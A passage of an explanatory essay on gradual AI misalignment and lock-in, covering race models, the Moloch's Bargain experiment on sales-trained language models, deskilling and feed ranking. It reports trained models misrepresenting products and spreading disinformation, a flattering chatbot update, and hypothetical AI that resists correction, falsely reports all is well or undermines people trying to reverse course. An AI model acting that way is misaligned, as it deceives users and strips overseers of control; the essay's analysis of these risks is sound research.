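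Sceptics of Christiano's story think people normally try a powerful new method on everything, quickly notice where it gives absurd results and keep it for the problems it solves well. However, Dantzig could reject a diet with 500 gallons of vinegar because he saw the menu before he ate anything and already knew what a reasonable meal looked like. When a system acts on its own, people don't get that chance to object. Dantzig would also have been much less likely to notice that a plausible diet was slightly short of some vitamin, and proxy drift is more like that kind of shortfall.

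The same sceptics pointed out that companies had deployed machine learning widely by the end of 2019, with little sign of the damage Christiano described. Defenders replied that AI still played a very small part in the economy, while his story is about a world where it does most of the work. They also cited disputes over the fairness of automated decisions, and Russell's claims about social media. Obermeyer's study, published in October 2019, had already provided a well-documented case of a proxy doing harm on a large scale.

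The objection is weaker now that researchers have found people approving of wrong answers, flattery and advice they may regret. But the harms they have measured are modest, and nobody has demonstrated the general loss of human control that Christiano fears. Such a loss may not be under way, or it may still be too small to detect. The findings also give the optimists some support, because researchers obtained them within a few years of chatbots coming into wide use. Blatant cases can come to light much sooner. In 2025, users noticed that a ChatGPT update was flattering them, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

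Optimists can also argue that AI systems leave better records than human institutions do. The misreporting of crime in New York came to light partly because officers were willing to talk about it. A company can store every conversation its chatbot has. Researchers can put the same question to a model a thousand times or compare it with an older version. They can also compare different models under the same conditions, which would be very hard to do with police departments. Cheng and colleagues, for example, gave 11 models the same dilemmas.

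Chatbot companies decide who may study their records of users' conversations. These records show what people typed, but little about how their lives went afterwards. To protect users' privacy, Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow anyone over the months in which small harms might add up. Obermeyer's team could find the flaw in the health algorithm because the hospital had recorded how sick its patients were. To do the same for chatbots, researchers would have to link conversations to school, medical or employment records, which would require users' consent and the companies' cooperation.

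## How fast does competition remove cautious firms?

Better records would help people see the damage sooner, but people would also have to be able to act on it. In the earlier model, their ability to act depended on the cautious firms' share of the market, which fell at a rate set by the growth advantage s. The model did not include how that share falls. A cautious firm can close, survive but grow more slowly than its rivals, or stop being cautious.

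### Closing, shrinking and copying

The economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that markets select firms without anyone planning it. In his account, firms survive if they make a profit, whatever their reasons for acting as they do, and "those who suffer losses disappear". He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they choose at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long only the travellers on that road are still moving. If someone moves the petrol to another road, travellers stranded there can set off again. A new rule that rewards care would similarly help cautious firms recover, but only if some of them still existed.

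Alchian also expected firms to copy whatever successful firms have in common, because the imitators can't tell which features caused the success. A cautious AI firm might drop its safety tests because the market leader doesn't run them, even if the leader owes its success to something else. Imitation can therefore remove caution even where caution costs little.

Suppose ten equal firms share a market and five of them are cautious. The cautious share would fall from 50% to 20% if three of the five closed and bolder rivals took their customers, if all five survived with 4% of the market each, or if three copied their bolder rivals. If three close, only two careful products remain, and the staff who made the other three have moved on. If all five shrink, customers can still choose among five careful products. If three switch, they still have staff who remember the old methods, so a new rule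 could make them cautious again fairly quickly. But they would lose that knowledge as those staff left. If a fifth left each year, about half would be gone after three years.

Bolder methods can also spread much faster through copying than through firms growing or failing. If bolder firms have a growth advantage of 5% a year, cautious firms' share of the market takes 59 years to fall from half to 5%. If about a tenth of the remaining cautious business also switched to bolder methods each year, the fall would take about 16 years.

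Asking managers may not reveal that their industry is changing. In one of Alchian's examples, wages rise and every businessman truthfully says that he hasn't adjusted his workforce. The industry still comes to use less labour, because firms that already used less of it are more likely to survive. Every AI firm could likewise truthfully report that its safety practices had not changed, even as the average product came to be made with less care.

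A regulator can impose caution on a market that has no cautious firms. The Clean Air Act required American carmakers to cut pollution that none of them had chosen to cut, and they then found a way to do it. The earlier model is too pessimistic where a government can impose a rule and firms still know how to follow it, because it assumed that a market can't become cautious again once the share of cautious firms falls below some threshold. Careful firms still make such a rule easier to pass, because they would gain from it and they show that it is feasible.

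### When the rivals are states

No authority can control rival states the way a government can control rival firms. A state that restrains its own AI companies can't make other states do the same, and it may fear for its security as well as its income. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies that delay a release for more testing risk losing customers to less careful competitors. It adds that governments increasingly see AI development as economically and strategically important, which gives them a reason not to impose such delays on their own companies.

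Treaties can partly replace a higher authority, as the Montreal Protocol did. But the papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argue that traditional arms control is poorly suited to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. They propose new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

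Two rival firms may sometimes hold back without a treaty. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Development becomes dangerous once capabilities pass a safety threshold, which safety research raises over time. When the firms are level, both pause if they are only slightly above the threshold and race if they are far above it. A plausible reason is that each firm gains more than it loses from a short wait for safety research, but not from a long one. Rivals therefore have limited time to choose restraint, because they lose their reason to stop once they are too far past the threshold.

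*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that its results may also apply to competition between the United States and China. Trust would be harder to maintain there, because governments have strong reasons to hide what their most advanced systems can do. The paper notes that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain in this kind of race.

### Racing to release and waiting to learn

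Competition can also make firms wait too long. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI product now or test it first and perhaps release it later. Tests may miss a danger, but once a firm releases its product, everyone learns whether it is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half the market if its rival follows.

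Suppose a safe product earns 100 in each of two periods for a firm that has the market to itself. Each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and a successful early firm keeps 70% of the market. Firms that sell at the same time split profits equally, and each pays half as much for an accident as it would if it had the whole market. The table uses the model's formulas to show one firm's expected profit over both periods in three cases. In the first two columns of figures, tests catch every unsafe product, and an accident costs a firm with the whole market 470. In the last column, tests catch 70% of unsafe products, and an accident costs such a firm 700.

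| What the firm does | Both products have the same flaws | Flaws are unrelated | Same flaws, weaker tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits, and its rival waits too | 40 | 48 | 4 |
| Releases while its rival waits | 42 | 47 | −4 |
| Waits while its rival releases | 24 | 35 | 24 |
| Releases, and its rival does too | 33 | 41 | 10 |

When the products have the same flaws and tests are perfect, each firm earns more by releasing early, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release early and earn 33 each, although each would have earned 40 if both had waited. If the flaws are unrelated, each firm prefers to wait if its rival waits and to release if its rival releases. Both may wait, or they may start a race that neither wanted because each fears the other will release first.

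When firms use similar technology, a race is more likely because an early lead is more valuable. If two firms' products have unrelated flaws, one may be safe and the other unsafe, and the firm with the safe product gets the whole market even if it waited. If the products have the same flaws, a safe product always has a safe rival, so a firm that waited has to win customers from an established competitor. Shared flaws are a realistic assumption because companies already build many AI products on the same few models.

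With weaker tests, each firm would rather let the other release first, because the rival's release reveals whether its own product is safe at no risk to itself. Both firms wait and earn 4, although they would have earned 10 by releasing together. In the general model, the firms race when the chance of an unsafe product is low. As that chance rises, they start waiting for each other, and when it rises further, waiting also maximises their joint profits.

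Choi and colleagues recommend making firms liable for enough of the harm that they weigh it against their profit the way society would weigh it against the total benefit. Firms can still race each other even when their joint interests match society's, so Choi and colleagues also suggest reducing the advantage of going first or regulating risky releases directly.

This model fits slow damage poorly, because its firms learn within one period whether a product is safe and can withdraw it without further harm. If damage stays hidden for ten years, a firm learns little by watching a rival and may never face an accident claim. It then has less reason to wait, but it still gains from moving early.

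Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe. In their model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

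Above a critical number of firms, they race even though the expected payoff from reaching AGI has become negative. Dziuda explains, in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part. Suppose the race has a 60% chance of ending in a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100, and otherwise the winner gains 100. Even the winner's expected payoff is then −20. But if the others will race anyway and the risk stays the same, a firm that stays out expects to lose 60, while a firm that joins with a one-in-four chance of winning expects to lose only 50.

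In the model, one firm can reduce the danger by credibly committing to move slowly and spend more on safety, because its rivals then have less reason to hurry. Firms also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a common rule would relieve the pressure on all of them. Restricting firms' resources can backfire, because when few firms are racing, giving each one more resources can reduce the danger, although it always brings AGI sooner.

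In both models, firms become reckless without any of them going out of business. They start out alike and face the same incentives, so each chooses how cautious to be. They could abandon caution as soon as the incentives changed, much faster than the growth formula implies, and could return to it if a rule changed the incentives back. Neither model specifies when these changes would happen, and neither includes the slow loss of skills that would make becoming cautious again harder.

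### Language models trained to win

A firm can become less cautious without deciding to if it trains its AI to win customers and the AI learns to mislead them. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. They wrote two versions of each text. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people from short biographies, and each person chose one version. El and Zou then trained the models on the versions that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

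Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on about 1,000 new products, candidates or stories. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the texts for several kinds of harm. The table shows the results for text feedback, with win rates given in percentage points above 50%.

| Measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: gain in win rate | 0.5 | 5.9 |
| Sales: pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
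| Elections: gain in win rate | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: gain in win rate | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouragement of unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by 29%.

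The paper's headline figures make the effect sound larger than it is. Its "188.6% more disinformation" means that the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales, measured by the choices of simulated customers, with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales gain comes from the simpler training method and the rise in deception from text feedback. Misleading pitches rose from about 9 to 13 in 1,000 for Qwen and from 23 to 26 for Llama. Chance could explain both of those increases, but not Qwen's increase in social media disinformation.

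The deception also explains little of the models' gains. Even if each of Llama's additional misleading pitches had turned an even contest into a certain win, together they would have added less than 0.2 points to its win rate, which rose by 5.9. Even Qwen's additional false posts could account for at most about a fifth of its gain on social media. If this holds in real markets, a firm could train its software to sell, reject the misleading messages and keep most of the benefit. However, the calculation relies on GPT-4o to detect deception, and it may have missed milder exaggerations.

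El and Zou checked GPT-4o's verdicts by hand on 20 examples of each harm, ten it had flagged and ten it had passed. Its verdicts mostly matched theirs, though it missed several cases of unsafe encouragement. Ten clean examples are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 1%, about the same as Qwen's original rate of misleading pitches.

Results also varied with the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by traits such as age, income and education. The models' win rates were about the same as before or higher, and misrepresentation and populism again increased on average. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

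Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), close to the result with simulated customers. But they only said which description would make them more likely to buy, and didn't buy anything. A simulated customer never discovers that the silicone case is plastic, sends it back or leaves a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could punish false claims in ways their audience could not. Such punishment would help more with products that customers can inspect than with political claims that they can't easily check.

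Training can also make a model less deceptive. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a test of a model with an initial deception rate of 21%. Training towards business goals raised the rate to between 23% and 25%, while training towards honesty lowered it to 17% or 18%. The paper presents these small differences as only suggestive. If they hold up, a firm that had copied its rivals' training could undo at least some of the added deception by training its model for honesty, without rebuilding its product.

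Suppliers can sometimes restrain all their customers at once. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on election material, OpenAI's service rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training models to sell products or attract attention on social media.

### How large is the growth advantage?

The growth advantage s is how much faster firms that use AI carelessly grow than firms that use it carefully. The best-known business figures from 2026 mostly describe the spread and effects of AI use in general, but they can still show whether AI is changing firms' fortunes fast enough for a large s to be plausible.

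*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The two figures may cover different groups of companies, and a company may profit from AI without being able to measure it. Still, agents spread quickly without a matching rise in reported profit effects, as we would expect from Alchian's account of imitation, in which firms that can't tell what works copy other firms.

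In software, much of the productivity gain from AI is lost before it reaches customers. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) reports that Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Judging the competitive advantage from AI by the amount of code produced would therefore greatly overestimate it.

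A 30% gain in sales would imply an s of 0.3 only if it recurred every year. If firms with half of a market's sales grew by 30% once and the others stayed the same size, the others' share would fall from 50% to about 43% and then stop falling. The gains may recur if AI keeps improving and careful firms adopt each improvement late.

AI use is also spreading among smaller American businesses, though most still report none. On the same US Census question, adoption rose from 18% to 22% of firms in eight months, according to figures from August 2026 in the Minneapolis Federal Reserve's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*. That is a rise in the log-odds of adoption of about 0.38 a year, while McKinsey's figures for agents imply about 0.59. If firms abandoned caution at those rates, the cautious share would fall from half the market to 5% in about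 eight years at the slower rate and five at the faster. But a firm that adopts AI may use it carefully, so these rates show how fast a practice can spread rather than how fast caution is disappearing.

The weak effects on profits and downloads suggest that s is still small for most ordinary firms, perhaps no more than a few per cent a year. Averages could hide a few careless firms that are growing very fast, and those firms matter most for competitive selection. A better estimate would require following firms that use similar AI systems but differ in how much they test them or let people overrule them. It would also require counting the customers and money that careless firms later lose to accidents.

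### The case of Anthropic

Competition should act faster on the companies that develop the most advanced AI, because a model can fall behind within months. Anthropic, which has a reputation for being more cautious than its rivals, had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor (February 2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

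Anthropic was growing extremely fast at the time. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, which amounts to tripling in three months (Clubic, May 2026, *'It surprised us'*). Annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a single source cited by Reuters (August 2026) in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*. The Business Times (August 2026) reported a lower figure for OpenAI, Anthropic's largest rival, in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. Companies may calculate run rates differently, but these figures don't fit the idea that a reputation for caution quickly ruins a developer.

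They also don't show that a firm can be cautious without losing much business. A promise to pause has little effect on business until something triggers it, so fast growth under the old policy doesn't mean that Anthropic could have stopped for months and kept its customers. If all the growth in that first quarter had depended on new models, a company that released none would have ended the quarter at a third of the size it could have reached. Anthropic may also have grown because its models were good at programming, and its reputation for safety may have made little difference.

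One successful company is also weak evidence about the average effect of caution. Alchian illustrated the problem with two million Parisians who pair off to toss coins for eight hours a day. Each pair stops once its players' scores are level again, but about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years through luck alone. To estimate s for AI developers, researchers would need to know about careful companies that failed to raise money or never started, as well as the one that became famous.

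Anthropic's change of policy is closer to imitation than to exit or loss of share. The company moved towards its rivals' practice while its business was expanding, so data on surviving firms or market shares would not have shown the change. It has not stopped pausing entirely. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that the company suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks in 2026. But a pause that depends on having a lead gives competitors less reason to slow down than an unconditional promise would. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals respond to a commitment because they believe the firm will keep it even when doing so is expensive. A rule that bound every leading developer could restore the old promise without requiring Anthropic to fall behind, if the company still had the staff and methods to carry it out.

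## When does going back become too costly even if everyone agrees?

A rule that binds every developer removes the penalty for going first, but it can't bring back people who have left or skills lost through lack of practice. *Dependence* is reliance on AI systems after the skills, staff or institutions that could replace them have gone. It is one of five mechanisms that Clarke thinks could turn proxy drift into lock-in.

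### Five ways to get stuck

Three of the mechanisms interfere with the decision to change course. The first is the collective action problem, in which whoever holds back loses ground to rivals. The second is regulatory capture, in which people who profit from the systems lobby against limits. Clarke's example is Facebook, which knew misinformation was spreading on its site and still spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019. The third is genuine ambiguity about whether anything is wrong, which favours people who think all is well, since they can cite rising figures. All three have delayed action on climate change, but governments can impose rules on rivals and overrule lobbyists, and evidence can resolve the ambiguity.

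Even after people decided to act, dependence and opposition would hinder them. To illustrate dependence, Clarke imagines research showing that electricity will eventually make the future worse. People would look for flaws in the research and ways to modify the power network, but they would be very unlikely to give up electricity. Societies could also lose the means to replace AI. If machines did most of the work of doctors and lawyers, societies would probably close most medical and law schools to save money.

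As in Christiano's story, the AI systems themselves oppose going back, and how far they would take this depends on how general they are. An automated police service that tries to minimise complaints before the end of the day has no reason to run a long campaign telling the public that complaining is useless, but it might still give better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system could distract its opponents with other issues, cut funding for research on alternatives or undermine the people leading the effort to go back.

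Clarke is inconsistent about dependence. His summary groups it with opposition as an explanation for permanent lock-in, but he later says the first four mechanisms, including dependence, make going back slow and expensive, and that people might overcome them by retraining and accepting some disruption. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented under Clarke's essay that dependence and opposition are the main reasons he expects lock-in, and that the other three matter less. Dependence is probably a delay of very uncertain length. People once learned these skills without machines and could do so again, but they might not accept the disruption in the meantime.

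### Do doctors lose skill when AI helps them?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) investigated whether doctors who use this software become worse at finding adenomas without it. Four Polish centres introduced the software at the end of 2021 and then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it, according to The Hospitalist. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before and after the change. Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). If AI caused the fall, they missed adenomas in about six more patients per hundred.

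The later patients were randomly assigned to have AI or not, but the comparison between the two periods was not randomised. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists trends over time, changes in the mix of patients and seasonal variation as other possible explanations. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones, so a change in patients' ages could affect the detection rate. The fall remained after the researchers allowed for age and sex, but patients may have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

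The fall was also larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. This surprised the researchers, but chance alone could produce it, because a centre with an unusually good three months tends to do worse in the next three. The published margin of error, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, matches a calculation that treats all 1,443 procedures as independent. Since only 19 doctors performed them, the true uncertainty is probably larger.

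A later trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

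| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Unaided, after using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors appear to have kept over half of what they gained with AI, mostly because the three with the lowest initial rates performed only 14 to 25 procedures each in the last phase and so counted for less in the average. If every doctor had repeated their initial rate, the group would have scored 35.8%. After adjusting for such differences, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant lasting gain or loss.

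For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall of about five percentage points, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The results may also differ because AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they had little reason to rely on it. In both countries, doctors still examined every patient themselves, and a hospital could have them practise without AI at any time. Dependence on AI would be much greater if doctors stopped doing the examinations.

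### A model of collapsing skill

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, modelled how such losses might feed on themselves. Let H be people's skill at a task, from 0 for none to 1 for full skill, and let D be the share of the work they hand over to AI. Skill changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term represents learning, which shrinks as D rises because people learn only from work they do themselves, and grows with H because they build on what they already know. The small number ε, normally 0.01, represents textbooks, schools and other ways of starting again from nothing. The second term represents forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting. In a second equation, people delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others around them delegate.

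In simulations with 100 people, average skill stayed above 0.80 as long as AI capability, measured on the same scale, was below 0.80. It dropped to 0.59 when AI capability was 0.85, to 0.16 at 0.90 and to 0.05 at 0.95. A small improvement in AI near 0.85 could therefore leave people far less able to manage without it.

This threshold follows from the model's equations and the random variation added in the simulations, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has observed it. Without the random variation, people who start with full skill and delegate nothing are pushed into dependence only when AI capability reaches 1. Park and colleagues set the forgetting rate from four studies, including the Polish one, but used only one figure for skill loss from each. A model with an adjustable forgetting rate can match any single figure, so the match is not evidence for a threshold. They also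 describe the Polish result as a decline after the AI was removed, although the centres were still using it for other patients.

The equation does explain why recovery would be slow from near zero. If people stop delegating altogether and α is 0.05, those with half of full skill gain about 0.013 per time step, while those with none gain 0.0005, about 25 times less. Solving the equation gives about 92 steps to get from no skill to half. The paper's supplement gives about 2,000 steps, apparently because its estimate leaves out the way learning speeds up as skill returns. The simulations don't define how long a step is, so 92 steps could mean an expensive retraining programme if each is a week, or longer than anyone's career if each is a year.

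The same thing happens when a profession runs short of teachers. Suppose each surgeon can train one more every five years and nobody retires. A country with half the surgeons it needs would have enough after five years, while a country with only 1% would need about 33 years. Better training materials and schools would help, just as raising ε from 0.01 to 0.25 in the model cuts the recovery from 92 steps to about 29.

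Regular practice also slows the loss. With AI capability at 0.90, reserving 20% of tasks for people raises their eventual skill from 0.16 to 0.31. People would still have lost over two-thirds of their skill, although Park and colleagues present this as preserving 92% more. Reserving 40% of tasks raises their eventual skill to 0.53.

### Klarna brings people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that a chatbot built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month. By Klarna's estimate, the chatbot did the work of 700 full-time agents and cut the average time to resolve an enquiry from 11 minutes to under two. About fifteen months later, in May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting again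 so that customers could always speak to a person.

The change was only partial. The chatbot kept handling most enquiries, and in late 2025 Klarna said it was doing the work of 853 agents. Klarna restored the option of human help, which is much cheaper than replacing the whole system.

Klarna could correct its mistake alone because the dissatisfied customers were its own, and better service could recover some of the cost of staff. Workers were also still available. Klarna had bought much of its customer service from outside companies that employed people to do the same work for other clients, and new agents can learn the job in weeks. If most large companies had used only chatbots for twenty years, Klarna would have had to rebuild the training as well as hire staff.

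Whether going back is worthwhile can depend on how long it takes to train replacements. Suppose an AI system does half of an industry's work and causes harm worth 5% of the industry's output each year. If the industry switches the system off at once, it loses half its output until replacements have learned the job. The avoided harm takes ten times as long as the training to make up for that loss. That is less than two years if training takes two months, but a century if it takes ten years. Few voters or shareholders would wait a century, even if they all agreed about the harm.

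Training people to take over while the AI system keeps running would be far cheaper than shutting it down first, but the harm would continue during the training. This only works if the system can safely stay on and enough people still know how to teach the job.

### Losing influence everywhere at once

Klarna's customers could complain or leave, and the company needed their money. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken this kind of influence throughout society. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers, customers and creators. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to consider what people want. For example, a government funded by taxes on AI companies might listen to its citizens less, as some governments funded by oil revenue already do.

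People can often use influence in one area to make up for a loss in another. Workers with little bargaining power can vote for better labour laws, and citizens with a bad government can organise through newspapers, churches or unions. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove these options because people would lose economic, cultural and political influence at the same time. Companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to shape politics, while AI systems that produce most news and entertainment could shape what voters want. The loss could then become effectively irreversible, even if no AI system set out to take power.

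Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, doubted in the online discussion of the paper that this could happen if developers could make each AI system do what its user intends at little extra cost. He argued that people with reliable AI advisers could ask them to watch for and help prevent a loss of influence. People who own shares or land would also still have wealth after their labour had lost its value. Greenblatt was more worried about a small group using AI to seize power.

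His objection is a serious problem for the claim that people could lose control even with obedient AI. It has less force against Christiano's story, in which AI systems aren't reliably obedient. An AI adviser trained to win its user's approval might falsely report that all is well. People who own nothing but their ability to work would also have little to bargain with, however honest their advisers were.

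### Does permanent lock-in need AI that resists?

Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose control without any influence-seeking system. Christiano has put more weight on such systems than his 2019 essay might suggest, in a comment that someone later copied into the discussion under the essay.

The commenter argued that none of Clarke's five mechanisms could permanently lock in badly aimed AI unless the AI sought power. Dependence might force people to keep using AI, but they could still fix its faults. YouTube, for instance, first recommended videos to maximise clicks and later changed its system to take account of what users said about them. The commenter saw no reason why, without power-seeking AI, collective action problems or ambiguity would be much harder to deal with in a few hundred years than now. Regulatory capture, in the commenter's view, would mainly leave the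 wrong people in charge of AI. The fifth mechanism, opposition, requires AI systems that resist.

Christiano replied that he also saw the catastrophic versions of his story about proxies as a form of power-seeking by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its users don't share. He wrote that "misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem is locked in". He thought a focus on measurable goals might also keep people from using AI to improve things like government, but he considered that a missed opportunity rather than a catastrophe in itself.

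The commenter is right that repairing AI is usually easier than giving it up. Power companies fitted cleaner equipment without cutting off anyone's electricity, and people could likewise replace a faulty AI system with a better one. But they would have to be able to tell which system was better. If the usual measures had become unreliable and the experts who could check them had gone, people might replace one faulty system with another for decades. In most places, farming stayed locked in for far longer, even though no system was resisting change. So dependence could make correction too difficult for a very long time, though it seems less likely to do so forever unless competition or opposition kept preventing a return.

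Competition might also produce AI that resists correction. Clarke thought people's prospects were better if AI consisted of many systems, each with limited tasks. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, replied under his essay that such a world might not last, because systems that can make long-term plans in the real world are very useful to anyone seeking economic, political or military advantage. Those systems are also the most able to resist correction.

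In the same discussion, Shah suggested that the last good opportunity to prevent failure would come while AI was still replacing individual people. By the time it replaced whole institutions, he thought, people would probably have long lost the ability to do anything about the future. If so, they would have to act while hospitals and police forces still employed staff who could take the work back, even though dependence might still seem a distant problem then.

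## Has visible harm from AI led to coordination so far?

People would have to respond to harm from AI much faster than they responded to lead or asbestos in order to act while hospitals and police forces still have those staff. There are a few cases to judge by. Social media companies have spent years ranking posts by how much reaction they provoke, a chatbot update in 2025 flattered its users, and in 2026 AI agents broke into another company's computers. How fast people responded depended on when they detected the damage, whether they agreed on its cause, and who had the power to stop it.

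### Feeds ranked by engagement

Facebook began ordering its news feed by popularity in 2009, and Twitter and Instagram moved from newest-first to ranked feeds in 2016. The ranking software predicts which posts a user will click, share, reply to or linger over, and shows those first. Companies call these actions *engagement* and use them as a proxy for what people want to see.

In January 2018 Facebook tried to improve its proxy. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour posts that started meaningful conversations between friends, which he thought better for people than passive scrolling. The company couldn't count meaningful conversations, so its software counted comments, reshares and emoji reactions. The Wall Street Journal (2021) used internal documents to describe the result in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*.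 Facebook's researchers found that outrage and falsehoods attracted comments and reshares, so the new formula spread them. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had turned to more negative messages because those spread further. Facebook weakened the effect for posts about politics and health, but an internal memo recorded that Zuckerberg didn't want to extend the fix if it noticeably reduced interactions. Facebook replied that political division long predated its ranking software.

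The documents came from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. Staff knew about the problem by 2019, about two years before the public did. The leak may also have made the next problem harder to find. Platformer reports that Meta, as Facebook's parent company was renamed in 2021, drastically cut its internal research and data sharing afterwards, which would leave fewer damaging studies to leak.

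Outside researchers had to work without the company's data. Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in a journal in 2025). They recruited 806 users in February 2023 and collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each user and, for comparison, the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then answered questions about the tweets in mixed order, without seeing which set each came from.

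The tweets chosen by the ranking expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Readers felt worse about those opponents after reading them. Readers also did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking had picked, although Twitter's own experiments had shown that ranking makes people spend more time on the site. When Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the tweets that people said they valued, it contained less anger and hostility. But it may also have shown people more views they already held, so optimising for stated preferences could introduce a different bias.

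The audit measured reactions to about twenty tweets, and people disagree about the effect of seeing such tweets for years. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved thousands of Facebook and Instagram users to newest-first feeds for three months around the 2020 American election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the sites, but their political polarisation did not measurably change. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues moved hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds on X, formerly Twitter, for ten days (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). Feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. So researchers have better evidence about what ranking selects than about its lasting effect on people,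 and the delay before political harm becomes visible has not clearly ended.

### What would people pay to leave together?

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested why many people don't quit a platform when they dislike what it does to them. In experiments with more than 1,000 American college students, they first asked how much money each student would want for deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. On average, users wanted $55 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram.

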